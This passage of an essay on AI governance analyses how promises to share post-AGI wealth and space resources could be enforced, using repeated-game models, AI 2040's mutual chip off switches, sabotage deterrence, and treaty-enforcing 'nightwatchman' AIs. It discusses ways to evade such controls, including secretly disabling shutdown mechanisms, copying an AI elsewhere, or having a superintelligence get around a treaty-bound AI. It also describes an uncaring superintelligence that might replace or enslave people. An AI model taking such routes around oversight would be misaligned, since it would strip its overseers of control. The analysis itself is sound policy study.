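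Selling too early could matter much more with galaxies, because doubts about whether anyone would honour the tickets would keep their price low. Suppose a ticket would be worth $10 million if honoured, but buyers thought the chance of that was only 1 in 10,000. They would pay at most about $1,000, and a poor person might sensibly accept. If the world did honour the tickets, the people who had bought them would own much of space.

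### Limits on private deals

A government could ban the sale of shares, as American law does with Social Security benefits. This would stop the rich from collecting other people's galaxies, provided the ban also covered thousand-year leases and loans secured on a share. But it would also prevent Bob from insuring himself, and someone with no use for a galaxy from exchanging it for a house.

A waiting period would give people time to learn what they own. Russia's vouchers instead had an expiry date, which pushed people to decide within two years. But if Bob has to wait until everyone knows how large the future is, Annie can no longer offer him anything. Exempting insurance would create a loophole, because Bob could agree to give up 99 of his 100 units in the large future for a few units in the small one, which is almost a sale.

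Tests of understanding would protect people who are confused or under pressure. They would also exclude some people who badly need insurance, and might leave the market mostly to the rich and well educated. Somebody would have to decide what counts as understanding, which societies still argue about for organ donation and euthanasia.

Forethought also suggests capping how much anyone can stake, perhaps at 10% of their future resources, so that even the worst decision would leave a person with 90%. But Annie could then give Bob only 1 unit in the small future. If he gave her 5 in the large one, each would get a little under a fifth of the benefit of their original deal. The cap would reduce the gains from long-shot bets less. Ava could stake 5 of her 50 units at nine to one and still nearly double her resources if her view proved correct. One buyer could still acquire a tenth of everybody's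 share, so the rules would also need to limit how much anyone can own.

Courts could also cancel ill-judged deals later. They already cancel contracts in extreme cases, such as those signed under duress, but poor judgement alone is not enough. A broader rule could release people whose reasoning was bad when they made the deal. But everyone who lost out would claim to be one of them, and Annie would be unlikely to insure Bob if he could take her 8 units in a small future and avoid paying her 30 in a large one. The two sides could reduce this risk by letting a future AI model decide whether to cancel the deal, as a US–China treaty might.

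The two caps together look like the best compromise. People would lose most of the benefit of insurance, but everyone would keep most of their share and nobody would have to judge anyone's wisdom. The caps would have done little for the Russians, who probably lost more to the insiders' majority stakes than by selling vouchers. Similarly, a galaxy that its owner can never sell is worth little to them if the company running the probes keeps everything it finds there.

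## What could hold a far stronger party to its promise

No court could force a company or country with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its promise. It would share only if sharing was in its interest, or if some earlier arrangement left it no choice. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of self-interest, without outside enforcement.

### Repeated dealing

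Two parties who expect to deal with each other for a long time can often trust each other without a court. Suppose a country receives *c* every year while it keeps an agreement. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount *d* for one year, then only *p* a year because the other side retaliates permanently. As in Fearon's model, δ is the weight the country gives to next year relative to this one.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). The country should therefore keep the agreement if

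c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

If cooperation yields 50 a year, cheating yields 80 once, and retaliation then leaves 20 a year, a party gains nothing by cheating as long as δ, the weight it gives next year relative to this one, is at least 30/60, or 0.5. For a government with a δ of 0.9, cooperation is worth 500 in total and cheating is worth 260.

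Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the other side took seven years to notice, the cheater would collect 80 a year until then, and later payoffs would be weighted by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is just too low for cooperation to last.

The condition fails if one act of cheating ends all retaliation. The cheat would then collect 80 every year, so *p* would equal *d*, and the inequality would require 50 to be at least 80. Patience makes cheating more attractive in this case, because a patient country cares more about the extra 30 it would receive every year from then on.

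In practice a country might only have some chance, *q*, of putting itself beyond retaliation. If it cares about its average income, the requirement becomes

δ ≥ (d − c)/((1 − q)(d − p)).

In the example, a 20% chance of success raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to about 0.63, and a 40% chance raises it to 0.83. At 50%, no δ below 1 is high enough, so an agreement can collapse well before either side is sure of winning.

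### What sharing would cost the winner

The penalty needed to hold the winner to its promise depends on how much the winner values the half it would give up. In Forethought's logarithmic model of a US–China deal, handing over half of the 10,000 units would lower the winner's utility only from 4 to 3.7, the same drop as going from 10 units to 5.

This winner would keep its promise if breaking it carried more than a 7.5% risk of ending up with 1 unit. If it had promised the loser only a tenth, a risk of just over 1% would be enough. A small chance of ruining the winner could therefore be enough for the weaker side to hold it to its promise, even if the weaker side could not win a war.

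A modest moral motive might also be enough. A president who would be ashamed to break a treaty, or who depended on officials who would be, might decide that gaining the other half wasn't worth breaking it.

A winner that valued every unit of resources equally would be much harder to restrain. It would lose half of what it valued by sharing, so only a risk of about 50% of losing everything would deter it from breaking its promise. Such a ruler would also be the least willing to settle for a share, so rulers of this kind may be more common among winners than among leaders in general.

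### Growing at the same rate

Two countries could agree to grow at the same rate to try to keep either from becoming dominant. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. After one year it would be only 25% larger, so a rival that checked every year would have time to respond. In AI 2040, governments confine AI-run industry to special zones that all of them monitor, and limit growth to one doubling a year.

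Forethought compares balanced growth to Cold War arms control, which relied on satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, but in an intelligence explosion, one side might gain a decisive lead in that time.

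Inspectors can count factories and large data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. A country could keep to its growth limit and still make a secret discovery that gave it a decisive advantage.

Differences in growth would also strain the agreement, even if neither side cheated. If bad policies slowed China down, the United States would have to hold itself back or help China catch up, and American voters might refuse to do either.

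### AI 2040's mutual off switches

The AI Futures Project's scenario goes further and lets each country disable the other's computers. First, inspectors from both countries monitor the chip factories and track down existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of the chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. It expects a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

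The United States then puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, each country's chips also work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If one side cheats, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the aim is to destroy the computing power added since the deal, so that neither side can use it to race faster than before.

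The threat has to work because the deal itself makes cheating more dangerous. Computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then, a rival that took several days to detect cheating or agree on a response would be too late.

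A party planning to break its promise could also prepare. It might send troops to protect the data centres, copy its AI elsewhere before they were destroyed, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism.

Forethought worries most that the other side would choose not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Here, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, since it would expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the United States would do the same to China. China's leaders would have to lose most of their physical economy to punish a violation they might not be sure had happened.

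China would have a further reason to hesitate. In 2040 it has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but both countries also keep some chips in storage, where the other cannot destroy them. If only the stored chips survived, China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan fears that China might trigger the destruction on purpose, because its economy may depend less on AI chips. The United States may be tempted too, because its lead in computing would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1, according to Forethought's figures.

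The same critic objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping "bargain and threaten" over a new training method until they agree to ban it. Experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can show that a country has launched missiles. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better arrangement.

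Smaller penalties would help. A country could withhold the "continue" messages from a tenth of its rival's chips for a week, then restore them once the rival had let inspectors in. Leaders would be more likely to carry out this threat than one that wrecked both economies. But the penalty would be too weak to stop a country that was days away from winning.

Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would have about a 70% chance of at least one within ten years.

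Canada and Mongolia would also have to cooperate as hosts. Both would be hard to keep neutral, because Canada is an American ally and Mongolia borders only China and Russia. Friedman doubts that China's political system could accept independent auditors and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. Without both auditors and disclosure, neither side could be confident enough that the other had violated the agreement to act on it.

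Forethought leans towards limiting the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, less computing power would be available for a sudden race. But stolen software is easier to hide than a data centre, and AI that advances through better software may be harder to understand than AI that advances through more chips.

### Threatening sabotage

A country could also threaten a rival's AI projects without a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks had proposed with two other co-authors earlier that year. States would warn one another that they will sabotage any project that seems about to produce superintelligence. They might begin with minor cyberattacks and, if the project continued, eventually bomb its data centres.

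The threat of sabotage is plausible for now because data centres are large, hot and difficult to put underground, and most AI companies have weak security. Sabotage also has an advantage over the permanent retaliation in the repeated game, because the weaker state would act before its rival became dominant.

The saboteur has to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that one trigger be a large group of AI systems designing their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argues that such limits are unclear and hard to monitor. It also expresses doubt that sabotage could reliably stop progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress is hard to monitor. A government that sees too little may attack a harmless project or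 miss a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their strategy. That is true, but it doesn't show that the threat would work. They also expect the dangerous stage to last months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. Rivals would not have that long if a large stock of idle chips let a project finish in days.

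Deterrence through sabotage is meant to hold only for some years, while states develop inspections and enforceable agreements. Buying that time seems like its most realistic use. Sabotage can stop a rival from becoming dominant, so a weaker country could offer to refrain from it in return for a guaranteed share of future resources. But it would have to get the guarantee, and some way of enforcing it, before the leader had protected or hidden its systems, because sabotage can't force a rival that is already dominant to share.

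### AI systems that uphold the treaty

A country might bind itself to a treaty by giving control of important weapons or infrastructure to an AI built to uphold the treaty, even against the country's own leaders. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the people who could give the order. An AI could respond more precisely, with a small penalty for a small violation.

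The AI could also punish its own side for breaking the promise. Suppose a winner with 10,000 units of resources had promised to hand over 5,000. If the AI would reliably destroy 6,000 of the 10,000 units in response to a broken promise, the winner would keep 5,000 by sharing but only 4,000 by refusing. Sharing would therefore be the better choice even for a winner who values every unit equally.

AI 2040 ends with the United States and China letting AI systems control nuclear weapons and other decisive instruments of power. This happens around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are safe. The US president and the Chinese leader still make ordinary policy, but if either ordered a nuclear launch to carry out a coup, the AI would refuse.

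The other country would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden override. Inspectors could examine its code and training, but its owner might have built a second AI that the treaty did not bind. A winner might also ask its superintelligence to find a way around the treaty-bound AI. The device therefore has to cover every system that could challenge it, and the parties have to install it while they can still inspect each other.

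Forethought also considers a military that the United States and China would build together and put under the control of an AI loyal only to the treaty. The military would need to be strong enough to defeat either country. In the past, someone could have captured such a force, for example by bribing its generals, and used it to rule the world. Forethought hopes the two countries could design an AI that both could check and nobody could tamper with.

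If the enforcer worked, the weaker country would no longer depend on the stronger one's goodwill. But the enforcer would have a decisive strategic advantage, so a mistake in its design could leave both countries powerless. Shared kill switches, like those in the plan for a jointly owned AGI project, would let people stop it, but they would also let an aggressor disable it before attacking.

Two countries could instead merge some of their functions until neither could easily manage alone. European states did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 shows that a member can still leave if it accepts the consequences. AGI could make leaving much easier by quickly replacing whatever a country had relied on its partners to provide.

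Forethought is unsure whether any of these devices would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because countries could combine several. But it worries that officials would find the most promising ones too strange to trust. That is a serious obstacle, since officials would need to adopt them before anyone had tested them in a crisis.

### Expiry dates and small steps

Two countries with a temporary deal might start racing again as its deadline approached. In theory, the deal could collapse much sooner. In the final year, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because each expects this, neither has a reason to cooperate the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments may not reason that far ahead.

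The parties could sign a 20-year deal and renew it every year so that it never reached its final year. If one side refused to renew, the other would have 20 years' warning. That warning would be valuable in ordinary times, but worthless if the side that refused could become dominant within a year.

Dividing an exchange into small steps also reduces the gain from cheating. If cheating at any one step yielded 53 instead of 80, with the other numbers in the repeated game unchanged, the minimum δ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. For example, the United States and China could open one group of data centres to inspection at a time. But each side must still have something to offer at every step. A winner that is supposed to hand over galaxies in instalments can stop after the first if the loser has nothing to give in return.

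### Whether distance would protect the shares

Physical limits on attack might help protect each party's share once people leave the solar system. An attacker would have to carry its weapons across light years and slow down on arrival, while the defenders could use the energy of a whole star. If defence is easier than attack, each party could hold its share without trusting anybody.

The parties would still have to settle their shares first. Everyone now lives in the same solar system, where a dominant country could stop its rivals from launching anything. Even a probe that launched early could be overtaken. At half the speed of light, it would take about 5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. A rival's probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave 2.4 million years later and still arrive first.

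Distance also makes it harder to enforce promises between settlements. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, who each agree to spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the deal for more than two million years before he finds out. Even if the weight they gave to future outcomes fell by only a millionth with each year of delay, an outcome 2.5 million years away would have a weight of about 0.08, far below the 0.5 needed in the earlier example.

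Strong defences would also prevent anyone from stopping a settlement that tortured its inhabitants, or one whose experiments might destroy the rest of the universe. To reach new stars faster, settlers might also burn much of the energy they were competing for.

Forethought proposes putting a nightwatchman AI on every spacecraft to deal with these problems. Because the AI would be on board, it could prevent a violation instead of punishing it millions of years later. It would let new spacecraft leave only if they carried a copy of it. It could also check that Andy was keeping to the agreement, and perhaps collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone.

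People could use different designs so that one fault would not disable every nightwatchman. But if each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 designs was flawed. Using many designs is safer if a failure would harm only one settlement, but more dangerous if a single failure could destroy everything.

Central control is the greater danger. Forethought wants "legitimate authorities" to be able to update the code, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new threat. Anyone who took control of the updates could give orders to an unbeatable AI in every settlement. A country that became dominant before the first launch could also write the code to suit itself. The nightwatchmen could not make that country agree to a fair division, though they might preserve one for billions of years if it did.

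*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to making property in space permanent. If AI nightwatchmen enforced an unfair division, people who later recognized it as unfair could not overturn it by force. Forethought suggests that the AIs could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but by then the owners would have held their shares for a very long time.

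### Why the strong might leave something for the weak

Powerful rulers have often taxed their subjects instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that does not care about people. The reasoning applies equally to a government or company too strong to punish.

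Suppose the ruler can seize S this year, after which people produce little and it can take only s a year. Alternatively, it can collect a tax of T every year. It should choose the tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

This is the same condition as in the repeated game, except that lower production replaces deliberate retaliation. A ruler that could either seize 90 now and 20 a year afterwards or tax people 50 every year should choose the tax if δ is at least 40/70, or about 0.57. A machine that expected to last for centuries might be very patient, which would mean a high δ.

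Thompson finds two other ways weak people could protect themselves. If there are several powerful rulers, people can move to one that takes less, so each has a reason to limit what it takes. People could also produce only what they need to live on until a ruler pays them in advance for more, since a ruler can't steal goods that haven't been produced.

Both depend on people producing something that the ruler wants. Suppose machines could use the same land and energy to give the ruler 60 a year. If the ruler seized everything, it would get 90 now and 60 a year afterwards, compared with 50 a year from the tax. It would do better to replace the people, however patient it was.

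Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, think human labour could keep some value even if AI did every job better. For example, a machine might be able to do either $1,000 worth of research or ten repairs in an hour. A person who did one repair would free six minutes of the machine's time, worth $100, so its owner would gladly pay the person $50.

But if the owner could run an extra machine for $5 an hour, the same repair would cost 50 cents. The person might not be able to live on that, and the owner might prefer to run more machines on the land and energy that the person needs. Human labour therefore keeps its value only while extra machines are scarce or expensive.

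Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems could gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract not to destroy humanity would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it. Many small trades would give both sides an ongoing reason to keep the peace, at least while each had something to sell.

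Self-interest can lead the winner to leave people a share, but it does not make the winner keep its original promise. A self-interested ruler who had promised people half of everything would leave them whatever share kept them most productive, which might be far less. Thompson acknowledges that the best arrangement for the ruler could even be slavery, with enough food and medical care to keep people working.

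### The cases compared

Whether people are promised a basic income or shares matters most while states can still control AI companies. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that people who receive a basic income can influence these companies only through the politicians they elect. Shareholders could keep their votes and dividends even if a company moved abroad, as long as its new country enforced their rights. If no state could control a company, it could ignore both voters and shareholders.

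The table compares the main proposals and precedents, including some that would not themselves make anyone dominant.

| Case | Who could enforce it | When the temptation to break or avoid it is greatest | What would remain if the promiser became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The distributor, through the courts | When enormous profits are close or have arrived | Money already paid, and a debt the company could ignore |
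| OpenAI's former profit cap | The nonprofit's board and two attorneys general | When the company needed investors who wanted no cap | The cap has already gone; the foundation's shares and control would depend on the company obeying the law |
| Public stakes in American AI companies | Congress and the courts | When the government wants the money or the votes for itself | Dividends already paid, and shares that the winner could cancel |
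| Global fund for AI benefits | Nobody if payments are voluntary; other members under a treaty | When donors no longer need the recipients | Money already received and whatever it bought |
| Seabed revenue sharing | The International Seabed Authority and its members | When mining becomes practical | Money already paid, and legal claims to the reserved areas |
| Ban on claiming territory in space | Rival states, by making claims of their own | When one state can occupy territory that others cannot reach | A rule with no rival strong enough to defend it |
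| US–China division of resources | Each country, through retaliation or a jointly built enforcer | When one side becomes confident of winning | The winner's goodwill, and any enforcer it could not disable |
| Jointly owned AGI project | The founding countries, through votes, a divided key and kill switches | When one member can copy the AI or build its own | Kill switches, if they still worked and covered every copy |
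| Equal shares of space | Governments at first, and perhaps nightwatchmen later | Before the owners have settled their shares | Settlements that could defend themselves, or nightwatchmen the winner did not control |
| Private deals over future shares | Courts, or a third party holding the stakes | When the loser learns the result | Stakes already handed over, and whatever contracts the winner chose to enforce |
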